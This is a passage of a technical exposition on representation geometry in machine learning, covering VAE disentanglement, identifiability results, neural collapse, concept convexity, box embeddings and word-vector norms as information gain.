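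A higher β makes reconstructions blurrier because the codes carry less information. To study which features a VAE encodes when bits are limited, Burgess and colleagues used dSprites, a set of simple white shapes on a black background, and gradually raised the permitted KL divergence from 0.5 to 25 nats. At 3.1 nats (4.5 bits), the reconstructions showed only the shape's position. Its size had appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8.

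The model encoded position first because drawing a shape a few pixels from its true place produces a large pixel-by-pixel error. It encoded what the shape was only after position and size, though many people would name the shape first. The order in which a VAE encodes information therefore reflects the reconstruction error rather than human priorities. The model received the true factors as input, so the experiment shows how useful each factor is for reconstruction but doesn't show that a VAE would discover them.

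### The rotation argument

The standard Gaussian prior in two dimensions has a density proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre, so rotating the space leaves it unchanged. Suppose z₁ is an object's size and z₂ its angle. We can rotate the code by 45 degrees, replacing z₁ and z₂ with (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and have the decoder undo the rotation before drawing. The prior and the pictures stay the same, but moving along either new axis changes both size and angle.

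In an example from Rolínek and colleagues, three numbers describe a face: the direction a of the head, the brightness s of the skin and the length h of the hair. After a rotation, the first number of the code is 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h. The decoder can still recover all three factors, but no coordinate has a simple name. They prove that such a rotation changes neither the ideal VAE loss nor its usual approximation, provided the cloud of codes for each input can rotate too.

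In most VAEs used in practice, the encoder outputs one width per axis, so a cloud can be long along an axis but never along a diagonal. Suppose decoding requires a noise width of 0.1 in one direction and does not depend on the perpendicular direction. If the important direction is an axis, the encoder can use widths of 0.1 and 1, which gives a KL term of 2.61 bits (with means of 0). If the important direction is diagonal, the noise along it has a variance of (σ₁² + σ₂²)/2. The smallest KL term that brings this variance down to 0.01 is 5.22 bits, with both widths set to 0.1. The diagonal arrangement doubles the KL term without giving the decoder any more useful information, so training favours aligning the important direction with an axis.

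More generally, Rolínek and colleagues show that the noise pushes the decoder towards axes with perpendicular effects on the output. This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. They suspect that engineers restricted the clouds mainly to make calculation easier, hence "by accident" in their title. The restriction is one reason the axes settle in particular directions. Whether those directions match the factors a person would name depends on how the factors affect the pixels.

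### The impossibility theorem

Switching to a prior that changes under rotation, as a square does when turned 45 degrees, doesn't solve the problem. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves this for any z made of two or more independent factors, so that its density is a product p(z₁)p(z₂)… . Infinitely many invertible functions f leave the distribution of z unchanged but mix the factors completely, so that every coordinate of f(z) responds to every factor (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0) almost everywhere.

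We can build such a function by stretching each coordinate until its distribution is Gaussian, rotating the result, and then undoing the stretching. A similar trick swapped densities on the digit map.

One world can produce images from z, and another can produce the same images from f(z) by first undoing f. Each image is equally common in both worlds, so a method trained only on images must give the same codes in both. If the axes of those codes match the factors of one world, they mix up the factors of the other.

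The theorem covers the general case, and Locatello and colleagues say that disentanglement may be possible in practice if the data and the model have suitable structure. The theorem mainly casts doubt on interpretations of individual axes. If we rotate a space that has a region for cats, the region moves, but its codes still decode to cats.

To test existing methods, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six variants of the VAE, including β-VAE, with six strengths of the added penalty and 50 random seeds (starting points for the random numbers used in training). The seven image datasets all had known factors, and included dSprites and a version of it with patches of Munch's *The Scream* in the background. They scored the results with six measures of disentanglement.

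The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a good seed and a poor setting often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good setting. Reconstruction error and KL divergence, which don't require labels, did not reliably identify the good runs.

Using labels from one dataset to choose settings for another didn't help much either. The chosen settings did at least as well as random ones in 59.3% of trials, or 54.9% if the measure of disentanglement changed too. On the same dataset with the same measure, the figure was 80.7%. There was also no consistent sign that disentangled codes helped a classifier learn from fewer examples, but this was a weak test because few of the models were reliably disentangled.

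*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that the measures don't always agree on which codes are disentangled. A convincing row of pictures from a single trained β-VAE is weak evidence that its axes are stable, because another seed may give different ones. Without labels, we may not know which run to prefer.

### What extra information or assumptions can restore

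One reply is to give the method information besides the images. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarizes two influential results of this approach. Hyvärinen and colleagues showed in 2019 that an additional observed variable can reveal the factors if the factors are independent given its value and their distributions change enough with it. Khemakhem and colleagues applied the idea to VAEs in 2020 by letting the prior depend on such a variable.

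For example, suppose two independent Gaussian factors both have a variance of 1 in the morning, but variances of 1 and 4 in the afternoon. We can't detect a rotation from the morning's data alone. In the afternoon's data, a 45-degree rotation gives the new axes a correlation of magnitude 0.6, which shows that they are mixtures of the factors. The time of day helps even though it needn't describe either factor. Locatello and colleagues likewise recommend using weak labels, such as knowing that several images show the same object, and data with a natural order, such as video.

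Another reply is to assume more about how factors affect images. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, define a concept as a factor whose effect on the output is perpendicular to the effects of the others. Two effects are perpendicular if, when we slightly alter each factor separately and multiply the two resulting changes at each pixel, the products add up to zero. They prove that, under this condition and some smoothness requirements, the factors are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to the order of the axes and a separate stretching of each one.

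If the factors are independent, at most one may be Gaussian, since two Gaussian factors could again rotate into each other. If they aren't, every combination of their values must be possible. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a ball on a rectangular field. We can describe its position by length and width, or by distance and angle from a fixed point, and both descriptions have perpendicular axes. But only length and width can take every combination of their values. By the same reasoning, a round field would seem to favour distance and angle, so the shape of the data helps determine what counts as a concept.

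Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The result is consistent with the theorem, which allows for assumptions like theirs. More importantly, human concepts may not satisfy the assumption. Making a blurry white spot on a black background brighter raises the value of every pixel, and making it larger raises every pixel except the one at its centre. The product of the two changes is therefore positive at every pixel except the centre, so the sum of the products can't be zero. Brightness and size would not satisfy the assumption, even though most people would consider them separate properties.

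Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of identifiability in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training gives the same codes, apart from a simple change such as a rotation. Structural identifiability means that the codes match the true factors behind the data. A model could therefore learn the same codes every time it is trained and still have axes with no particular meaning.

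The inner codes of many networks, including autoencoders, are provably nearly the same across ideal training runs, up to rotation, reflection and shift. The remaining difference is small if the decoder roughly preserves distances. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions that are as independent as possible, can then find the rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the axes undetermined.

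An ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA matched or beat the best existing methods on artificial test images. On microscope images of cells, ICA separated biological differences from differences between laboratory batches. However, ICA fails if the codes are Gaussian in every direction, and the KL term of a VAE pushes them toward that distribution. To conclude that the axes match the true factors, Nelson and colleagues also need an assumption about how the world generates the data.

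Other results determine distances but not the directions of the axes. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) studies decoders for yes-or-no data in which each output depends on a weighted sum of the code's numbers. As the number of outputs grows, the data determine the decoder up to a rotation, even if training also learns the prior. A rotation preserves distances and volumes, so in this setting we could compare the sizes of regions but not name the axes. By contrast, in Simon and colleagues' setting we could name an axis "size", but we can still stretch it, so a short interval on it needn't be a narrow range of sizes.

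### Holes in the space of sentences

A VAE can also encode sentences. Ideally, a small step from one code would lead to a sentence with a similar meaning, but researchers have long suspected that the space contains holes where this fails. In *On the Low-density Latent Regions of VAE-based Language Models*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) looked for large holes in five kinds of VAE by checking whether each sentence had the same nearest neighbours before encoding, in the embedding and after decoding. Sentences whose neighbours changed most were not clearly worse in quality, according to either an automatic measure or human judges, who often disagreed with one another. Li, Peng and colleagues concluded that large holes may not exist, and suggested there might be many tiny ones instead.

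Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, searched for these holes by moving through the space in very small steps and decoding the code at each step. They divided the change in the output by the distance between the codes and marked a hole wherever this ratio was unusually large. Searching all 32 dimensions would have taken too long, so they used PCA to reduce them to between three and eight. They started in a small box around a few encoded sentences, moved along lines parallel to the axes and continued the search from each hole they found. They gathered 10,000 holes for each of the 20 combinations of five kinds of VAE and four collections of text.

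The holes were everywhere. In one three-dimensional search, a box with sides of about 0.1, in a space more than 5 wide, contained over 200 of them. But holes could still decode to sentences. One gave "the bridge was an old gentleman", which is odd but grammatical. Another gave "a crowd smiles at people", while the code right next to it gave "an old man plays with his dogs". Codes with the same coordinates in an untrained VAE produced strings of unrelated words.

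Li and colleagues measured sentence quality by perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the words less accurately. For a basic VAE trained on Yelp reviews, sentences from the holes had an average perplexity of 428, compared with 386 for sentences from right beside the holes and 18,241 for sentences from the untrained model. Perplexity was significantly higher in the holes than around them in 18 of the 20 combinations, but the difference was usually small.

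A hole is defined as a place where the output jumps, so it isn't surprising that neighbouring codes there give unrelated sentences. Text also consists of separate words, so a decoder can't change one sentence into another without jumping somewhere. Still, the number of jumps in such a small box is a problem for reading positions as meanings. Even if the whole area is full of grammatical sentences, we can't tell whether a code has the same topic as the codes around it without decoding it.

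### Least Volume: making the occupied set smaller

A VAE's training loss penalizes narrow clouds. Chen and Fuge (2024), in *Compressing Latent Space via Least Volume*, do nearly the opposite by penalizing an ordinary autoencoder for spreading out its codes. They multiply the standard deviations of the codes along each axis, which gives the volume of a box with those sides. The autoencoder is trained to shrink this volume while keeping its reconstructions accurate.

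The aim is to find how many axes are needed to represent the data. Suppose the codes lie on a diagonal line in two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 along the line. The standard deviation along each axis is 0.71, and the product is 0.5. If the encoder rotates the line onto one axis, the standard deviations become 1 and 0, so the product falls to 0 and we can drop the empty axis. In practice, Chen and Fuge add a small constant to each standard deviation, because otherwise one standard deviation near zero would remove most of the pressure to reduce the others.

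The penalty alone would have a useless solution, in which the encoder could make all the codes a thousand times smaller and the decoder could magnify them again. Chen and Fuge prevent this by requiring the distance between any two outputs to be at most K times the distance between their codes, where K is a fixed number such as 1. An axis along which the codes hardly vary can then have little effect on the output. If K is 1 and we freeze two axes with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02, the reconstruction error rises by at most √(0.01² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.022.

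For linear networks, the method gives the same directions as PCA. In nonlinear networks, Chen and Fuge found that axes with a larger standard deviation were almost always more important for reconstruction. They also proved that if reconstruction is perfect, the codes form a continuous copy of the data, with the same number of separate pieces. So although flattening the set changes its volume, the codes still identify the same images.

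The limit on the decoder also gives distance a meaning it lacked on the digit map. If K is 1, two reconstructions that differ by 5 in pixel distance must have codes at least 5 apart. If the codes for all the handwritten 1s fit in a region 2 units across, their reconstructions can differ by at most 2. We can no longer shrink that region freely by changing coordinates, because the decoder would have to magnify more than the limit allows. We could still stretch it, but that would usually increase the penalty.

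## Image classifiers and box embeddings: when training sets the size of a region

Least Volume shrinks the space all the codes occupy together. If the data have labels, training can instead shrink each class separately while pushing the classes apart. Other methods train a region's volume to equal a probability. In these last two designs, we know what determines a region's size, so it is easier to check whether a small region means anything.

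### Shrinking each class and expanding the whole

Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, measure the size of a set of codes by how many bits it takes to record one of them to a given precision. Let Z be a table with m columns, one for each code, and d numbers in each column. If ε is the error we are willing to accept, the coding rate is

R(Z, ε) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/mε²) ZZᵀ)

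where I is the identity matrix. The matrix ZZᵀ/m describes how far the codes spread in each direction. Its determinant multiplies those spreads together, much as we multiply the sides of a box to get its volume. The precision ε does the job of the grid cells on the digit map, so a smaller ε gives a higher rate.

In one dimension, with codes centred on zero, the formula becomes ½ log₂(1 + variance/ε²). If ε is 0.1 and the codes of all the classes together have a variance of 1, their rate is ½ log₂ 101 = 3.33 bits. If the codes of a single class have a variance of 0.01 around their own mean, the rate for that class is ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. Knowing the class therefore saves 2.83 bits per code.

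Yu and colleagues train a network to make this saving as large as possible. The saving resembles mutual information, but it can overstate how much information the codes carry about the class, because the coding rate treats each set of codes as one Gaussian cloud. With two equally common classes, the label has 1 bit of entropy, so no code can carry more than 1 bit about it, yet the saving in the example is still 2.83 bits.

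The example also measures each class's spread from its own mean, whereas the formula measures it from the origin. With one class near −1 and the other near +1, each class is as far from the origin as the whole dataset, so the saving drops to zero. The network therefore has to send the classes in different directions. Yu and colleagues prove that in the best solution, if there are enough dimensions, the classes lie in perpendicular subspaces (lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents through the origin).

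The best solution spreads each class out rather than squeezing it into a point. Suppose two equally common classes share a four-dimensional space, every code has length 1 and ε is again 0.1. If each class sits at a single point, in perpendicular directions, the rate is 7.65 bits for all the codes and 4.32 bits within a class, which saves 3.33 bits. If each class spreads evenly around a circle in its own plane, the rates are 13.32 and 7.65 bits, which saves 5.67 bits. Spreading out raises the rate within each class, but it raises the overall rate more. The length of the codes has to be fixed because otherwise the network could increase the saving by magnifying them all.

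When Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10 with 128-dimensional codes, each class spread over more than ten dimensions. The region of a class was small in that it used few of the available directions, but it still preserved differences between images of the same kind of object. By following the main directions within the bird class, for example, they could pick out visibly different birds.

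The method also worked well when some training labels were wrong. When Yu and colleagues randomly corrupted half of the training labels, the method classified 84.3% of test images correctly, compared with 60.4% for a network trained in the usual way. With a tenth of the labels corrupted, the two accuracies were nearly equal, at 91.2% and 90.9%. They leave open why the method is so robust.

In another experiment, they used no class labels. Instead, they made 50 altered copies of each image and treated each image's copies as a separate class. A clustering algorithm then sorted the resulting codes into groups that matched the true CIFAR-10 classes with 68.4% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the best earlier method and 22.9% for clustering the original pixels. This is good evidence under the prediction test, since the labels didn't shape the regions. However, maximizing the saving directly gave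 only 57.0%, so they adjusted the balance between expansion and compression. A person also had to decide which alterations leave an object's category unchanged.

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook from the same line of research, extends the idea to deep networks in general. It interprets their layers as steps of an algorithm that finds shorter and better-organized descriptions of the data.

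### Neural collapse

Most classifiers are trained for a simpler goal. Their last layer uses one list of weights per class to compute a score for that class from the code, then turns the scores into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the surprisal of the correct class under those probabilities. The regions shrink during training even though this loss has no term for their size.

Papyan, Han and Donoho reported this in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They kept training classifiers after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists the four changes that make up neural collapse:

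- The codes of each class converge on their mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths, with the same angle between every pair. That angle is as wide as possible.
- The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The classifier in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest.

With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is −1/(K − 1). Two classes end up in opposite directions, three at 120 degrees to each other, and ten at about 96 degrees. In a fully collapsed classifier for CIFAR-10, the mean for cats is therefore equally far from the means for dogs and trucks. The distances between class means no longer reflect which classes resemble each other.

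*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) explains the pattern with a model that leaves out the images and lets training place each code anywhere, as though the earlier layers could send any image to any point. The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights and codes. If the classes are equally large and the space has at least as many dimensions as there are classes, every optimal solution is collapsed. Language models usually don't meet the second condition, because they have far more possible next words than dimensions, and that many class means can't all be at equal angles.

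The optimal arrangement stays optimal when rotated, so the direction assigned to cats is arbitrary. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* also reports that networks whose last-layer weights were fixed at one such arrangement throughout training were about as accurate as networks that learned those weights. An engineer can therefore choose the direction for cats before training begins.

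Even the angles depend on engineering choices. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) studies networks trained with squared error, where each class's target is a list with a 1 in that class's place and 0s elsewhere. The last layer adds a constant, called a bias, to each score. As the penalty on large biases increases, the class means, now measured from the origin, go from the arrangement described above to a perpendicular one. The target lists are also perpendicular to each other, so the geometry partly reflects how someone chose to encode the labels.

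### The same collapse with random labels

If the theory can leave out the images, collapse should also occur when the labels are unrelated to them. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing every correct label with a random one. "Class 4" might then contain frogs, ships and horses, with nothing to distinguish them from those in "class 7". The networks were ResNet-18s and simpler four-layer networks of various widths.

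Large enough networks memorized the random labels with no training errors, and their codes collapsed. Wider networks tended to have lower training error and more complete collapse.

The region of random class 4 passes most of the usual tests for meaning, including separation, stability and use, at least on the training data. It is tiny, so its surprisal against a uniform reference is very high. It separates class 4 from everything else, and if the ten random classes are equally common, the codes carry the full 3.32 bits about the label. Retraining on the same labels should produce a tight cluster again, and no smooth change of coordinates can break up a cluster that has shrunk to a point. The last layer uses the position to compute its output. The region fails only the prediction test, because the network can't do better than chance at guessing a new image's label when that label will be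 drawn at random.

A tight region is therefore evidence that the network had enough capacity and training time to fit its labels, but not that the members of the class have anything in common besides the label.

The problem partly remains even with correct labels, because collapse describes only the training images. One ResNet-18 that had collapsed on CIFAR-10 classified 78.4% of new images correctly, while the same kind of network reached 99.6% on handwritten digits. Three training algorithms all led to collapse, but the resulting networks differed noticeably in accuracy on new images. A real cat region differs from the region for random class 4 in that most new cat pictures land in it, and we learn this by testing new pictures.

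*Feature Collapse* (2023) describes a related effect that depends more on the content of images and occurs in small patches rather than whole images. Patches that play the same role in the task, such as two different patches of grass, may get the same code. This is a better candidate for meaning than a collapsed class, because the patches are grouped by what they contribute to the answer rather than by an assigned label.

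### Convex regions as concepts

Gärdenfors's thesis that natural concepts are convex regions concerns the shape of those regions. If two shades are both red, any shade between them should be red too. According to *The Conceptual VAE* (2022), Gärdenfors bases the thesis on cognitive experiments, including evidence about how people divide the space of colours, and on the relative ease of learning convex regions. For example, someone who has seen two quite different cats can guess that animals in between are also cats.

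A convex region doesn't have to be small, since the region for "animal" can be just as convex as the one for "spaniel". Convexity also isn't enough to make a region a natural concept. Any square on the digit map is convex, including the one across the border between the 3s and the 8s.

Flat boundaries separate the classes in a classifier's last layer, so the class regions there are convex even in a network that has collapsed on random labels. Convexity in earlier layers is more informative.

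Tětková and colleagues measured convexity in two ways. For Euclidean convexity, a kind of use test, they took pairs of inputs that the model assigned to the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their codes, and ran each point through the rest of the network. The score is the share of points that the network still assigns to the class. For graph convexity, they linked every code to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest route through the links between two members of a class. The score is the share of intermediate codes on the route that belong to the class. This measure allows for regions that follow a curved surface.

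Both scores were well above what shuffled labels would give. On images of blood cells, for example, graph convexity was 78.4% before the model had learned the eight cell types and 98.9% afterward, while shuffled labels gave about 12%. The higher score after training fits with how classifiers tend to pull images of the same class together. The score before training is more interesting because the cell types hadn't shaped the network. The researchers had used them only to train a simple classifier on top of it, which defined the regions.

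Comparing the model with one trained on random labels would show how much convexity in the earlier layers comes from fitting labels of any kind. Shuffling the labels of a finished model doesn't show this, however.

A class's convexity before training is weakly correlated with how well the model recognizes it afterward. Across all data types, the correlation was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. When Tětková and colleagues later analysed 1,000 classes of photographs, they got 0.265 for graph convexity. Convexity therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in accuracy, and would be a poor guide to how well a model recognizes any single class. Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, thinks convexity might be a useful indicator of how well a model can learn a task (Jensen, 2025, *Peeking inside AI brains*).

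*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) found that the convexity of regions in image models correlates with the models' agreement with human behaviour.

### Drawing a region from a few examples

We often want to estimate a category's region from only a few members. The obvious method, fitting a Gaussian to them, almost always makes the region too small in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Three examples lie in a single plane, so they provide no information about how far the category extends outside it. A region can therefore look small because we have seen few members, regardless of what the category means.

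*Modelling Semantic Categories using Conceptual Neighborhood* (Bouraoui, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) uses related categories to correct for this. Conceptual neighbours are categories that are close to each other but don't overlap, such as fruit and vegetables. A point between the known members of two neighbours should belong to one or the other. Without further information, it makes sense to draw the boundary about halfway.

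Their method has three steps:

1. For pairs of categories with many known members, check whether treating the two as adjacent makes it easier to classify further members. If so, the pair probably consists of neighbours.
2. Train a classifier to recognize such pairs from sentences that mention both. A Wikipedia sentence saying that a hamlet is smaller than a village, for instance, suggests that the two are distinct but closely related.
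3. For a category with few members, use this classifier to choose likely neighbours. Fit one cloud to the category and its neighbours together, then divide the cloud among them.

They tested it on BabelNet categories with fewer than 50 known members. BabelNet is a large database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. They measured F1, which combines the share of true members that a method finds with the share of its choices that are correct. A cloud fitted to the category alone scored 22.3%. Treating every category with the same parent as a neighbour raised this to 44.2%, and choosing the four most likely neighbours raised it to 54.2%.

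Most of the gain came from enlarging regions that had been too small, which raised the share of true members found from 27.4% to 84.2%. Even with the best method, more than half of the items placed in the regions did not belong there. The method also did badly when it chose a poor neighbour. For example, it treated "undergraduate degree" as a neighbour of "bachelor's degree", although the two mean nearly the same thing, and so drew a boundary through a single concept.

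### Words as clouds and boxes

We can train a model to represent each word as a region from the start, instead of drawing regions around existing points. *Word Representations via Gaussian Embedding* (Vilnis and McCallum, 2014) represents each word as a Gaussian distribution. The narrow distribution of a specific word such as "dog" can then lie inside the wide distribution of a general word such as "animal".

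KL divergence can express this inclusion because it isn't symmetric. In one dimension, let "animal" have a mean of 0 and a width of 1, and let "dog" have the same mean and a width of 0.25. The divergence of "dog" from "animal" is 1.32 bits, while that of "animal" from "dog" is 8.82 bits. In *HyperLex* (2016), which evaluates how well models judge whether one thing is a kind of another, the idea is that if the cloud for "animal" can easily encode the cloud for "dog", then being a dog implies being an animal.

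But the widths depend on the training data. *Hierarchical Density Order Embeddings* (2018) notes that clouds trained on ordinary text often fail to place "dog" and "cat" inside "mammal", because people rarely write "I have a mammal". In such a model, the width of a cloud depends on how writers use the word, which doesn't always match how many things the word covers.

Box embeddings give size a stricter meaning. *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (Vilnis, Li and colleagues, 2018) represents each concept as a box inside a many-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The box's sides are parallel to the axes, so two opposite corners define it, and its volume is the product of its side lengths. Training adjusts the corners until the volume of each box is close to the probability of its concept and the volume shared by two boxes is close to the probability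 that both concepts apply.

Suppose the box for "animal" has a volume of 1/4, and the box for "dog" has a volume of 1/32 and lies entirely inside it. A third box, for "pet", has a volume of 1/8 and covers half of the "dog" box.

| Region | Volume | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| "animal" | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| "pet" | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| "dog" | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| both "dog" and "pet" | 1/64 | 6 bits |

Learning that something is an animal gives 2 bits of information. Learning that it is a dog gives another 3 bits, because the "dog" box fills an eighth of the "animal" box. Someone who learns "dog" first gets all 5 bits, and "animal" then adds nothing because the "dog" box lies entirely inside the "animal" box. Learning "pet" gives 3 bits to someone who knows nothing about the thing, but only 1 bit to someone who already knows that it is a dog.

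This calculation is the surprisal argument from the digit map, but here someone chose the reference distribution deliberately. The model defines probability as volume in the cube, and training fits the boxes to that definition, so we have a reason to prefer the cube's coordinates.

Boxes can also be separate, so a model can learn that nothing is both a dog and a plant. Vilnis and colleagues prove that an earlier method, whose regions extended to infinity in one direction, could not represent this. In that method, learning that something was a plant could not lower the probability that it was a dog.

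The exact position of a box matters much less than its size and overlaps. If the "dog" box moves within the "animal" box without touching any other box, none of the probabilities change, so training doesn't favour one place over another. A "dog" box near the centre therefore doesn't mean the model has learned that dogs are typical animals.

Vilnis and colleagues used WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, to test how well boxes represent "is a kind of" relations. Their model predicted whether one noun was a kind of another with 92.2% accuracy, or 92.3% when they added data on how often concepts apply together. This equalled the best result at the time, set by a method using Gaussian clouds. The boxes also beat earlier methods at predicting probabilities for descriptions of Flickr photographs, which tests their volumes more directly.

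The WordNet result is less impressive as a discovery of meaning, because the training data consist of "is a kind of" links. If the "spaniel" box is inside "dog" and "dog" is inside "animal", then "spaniel" must be inside "animal", even if the model never trained on that link. *Box Embeddings* (2021), which presents a software library for these models, uses the same kind of task. It trains on some of the links among 82,114 WordNet entries and tests whether the boxes recover the rest. The boxes organize a hierarchy that people wrote down, so swapping "dog" and "oak" throughout the training data would produce the same kinds of boxes with the names exchanged.

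*FALCON* (2022) uses more evidence from outside the hierarchy by learning concepts from images, descriptions and stated relations between concepts. It compared three kinds of embedding space, and boxes best represented which concepts are kinds of others. *TaxoBell* (2026) combines boxes with Gaussians to add new concepts to existing hierarchies, and it calculates the probability of one concept given another from the same ratio of volumes.

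### When smaller means more specific

In a box model, a region that lies inside another is more specific by construction. If the "dog" box lies inside the "animal" box, everything in it is an animal, and the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the "animal" volume to the "dog" volume is the number of bits that "dog" adds. This requires that training tied volume to probability and that the trained boxes fit the data, which we can check by comparing their volumes with observed frequencies.

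If neither box contains the other, their difference in size reflects only how common each category is. A box for "okapi" would probably be much smaller than one for "dog", and so have a higher surprisal, but an okapi isn't a more specific kind of animal than a dog. The sizes also depend on what we count. In *Modeling Fine-Grained Entity Types with Box Embeddings* (2021), the volume of a box is the probability that a mention in a text has a given type, such as "person". If we counted living things instead of mentions, the box for "insect" would be far larger.

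Training a classifier doesn't necessarily give more general classes larger regions. A network trained to tell animals from vehicles should collapse each class to a point, and so should one trained to tell spaniels from terriers. The region for "animal" would be no larger than the region for "spaniel", because the loss gives the network no reason to keep the more general class spread out. With the coding rate, the size of a class's region depends on how many directions are available to it, and a more general class may or may not use more of them.

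A model can use boxes without tying their volume to a probability during training, as *BoxE* (2020) does. It completes a database of facts, each of which links two entities through a relation such as "plays for". Every relation has one box for the entities that can come first and one for those that can come second. To compare sizes, *BoxE* reports the average side length of each box, which can be at most 2.

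Box size follows frequency for some relations but not others. The relation "has website" appears in 68 facts and has boxes with an average side of about 0.15, while "created" appears in more than 1,400 and has sides above 0.9. But "plays for" appears in over 300,000 facts, and its boxes have sides of only 0.28 and 0.47. "Is leader of" appears in fewer than 1,000, and one of its boxes has sides longer than 1. *BoxE* attributes this mismatch to the kinds of entities involved. Surprisal calculated from these boxes would suggest that "plays for" is rarer than "is leader of", although it is at least 300 times as common.

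## Word vectors: length as information and direction as a scale of meaning

Box embeddings can express information as volume, but a word vector is a single point with only a length and a direction. In some models, the length depends on how informative the word is, and certain directions match scales such as cruel to kind.

### Placing words by the company they keep

Skip-gram with negative sampling, a method from 2013, learns word vectors from plain text. It gives each word two lists of numbers, a word vector u and a context vector v. One step of training goes as follows:

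1. Pick a word from the text and another word from the few positions around it, such as "dog" and "vet".
2. Draw some random words as well. These are the negative samples.
3. Compute the dot product of u for "dog" with v for each of the other words, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.
4. Convert each dot product s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), that the pair came from the text.
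5. Adjust the vectors to raise this probability for "vet" and lower it for the random words.

As in a language model, the vectors for "dog" and "cat" end up pointing in similar directions because the words occur in similar contexts. Here, both vectors need high dot products with the context vectors of words such as "vet" and "fed". The vectors for opposites such as "hot" and "cold" can also point in similar directions because opposites share many contexts.

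### Length as information

If we see "the" in a text, we learn little about the words near it, because "the" occurs almost everywhere. If we see the name of a genus of dolphins, we learn a lot. KL divergence can measure the difference. Let p(w′) be the share of word w′ in the whole text, and p(w′|w) its share among the words near w. Then

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) ln [p(w′|w) / p(w′)]

where the sum runs over all words w′. The average of KL(w) over the whole text is the mutual information between a word and its neighbours.

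Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, connect this quantity to the length of the word vector. Their argument has five steps:

1. If training succeeds perfectly, p(w′|w) = νq(w′)exp(u·v′), where u is the word vector of w, v′ is the context vector of w′, ν is the number of random words per real one, and q is the distribution they come from. The word vector therefore determines which words appear around w, and how often.
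2. Suppose that some vector u₀ gives the average distribution p(w′). A word at u₀ would have a KL divergence of zero. Since KL divergence can't be negative, this is its minimum, and close to u₀ it grows with the square of the distance.
3. How fast it grows in each direction depends on how much the context vectors vary in that direction. If G is their covariance matrix, weighted by word frequency, then 2KL(w) ≈ (u − u₀)ᵀG(u − u₀).
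4. Training doesn't produce u₀, but the average of all word vectors, again weighted by frequency, is a reasonable substitute. Subtracting it centres the vectors.
5. Multiplying each centred vector by the square root of G, a step similar to what statisticians call whitening, absorbs G into the vector. The squared length of the result is about 2KL(w).

The approximation is least reliable for the words furthest from the centre, as a small example shows. Suppose there are only two context words, equally common, with context vectors of +1 and −1. Then G = 1 and u₀ = 0, so the approximation becomes 2KL ≈ u². For a word at u = 0.2, 2KL is 0.039 nats, close to the u² value of 0.04. For a word at u = 1, 2KL is only 0.66 nats, although u² is 1.

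To test the result, Oyama and colleagues trained 300-dimensional vectors on a text of 17 million words. Even without centring or whitening, squared length accounted for 83% of the variation in KL divergence (R² = 0.831) among words that occurred more than 1,000 times. With both adjustments, the slope between the two sides of the formula should be 1, but it was 1.384, or 0.909 when they used the average vector of "the", "of" and "and" as the centre.

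"The", "in" and "and" had the lowest KL divergences, at 0.04 nats. Rare words such as "dicrostonyx" (a genus of lemmings) and "stenella" (a genus of dolphins) had the highest, above 10 nats.

A position can therefore encode information, but not in the way that the surprisal argument for the digit map assumed. By the formula, a word with 10 nats of information lies about 16 times as far from the centre as "the", and there is more room farther out. The information is measured relative to average text, not a uniform spread of points over the space. It concerns the words that appear nearby in the text, and Oyama and colleagues found that length is more closely related to KL divergence than to the word's own surprisal, −log p(w).

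Whitening also makes length independent of the choice of coordinates. If we multiply all the word vectors by an invertible matrix and the context vectors by the matrix that cancels it, every dot product stays the same. The raw lengths change, but G changes too, in a way that keeps the whitened lengths the same.

However, length alone doesn't identify a meaning. The words "lemmings" and "dolphins" have almost the same KL divergence, at 10.31 and 10.24 nats, so we need the direction of their vectors to tell them apart.

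### How much of the length is just rarity?

Rare words have high KL divergences partly because we have seen few examples of them. If we count five words on either side, a word that occurs ten times has only 100 neighbours. Even if the word could appear anywhere, those neighbours can't resemble average text, which contains many thousands of different words.

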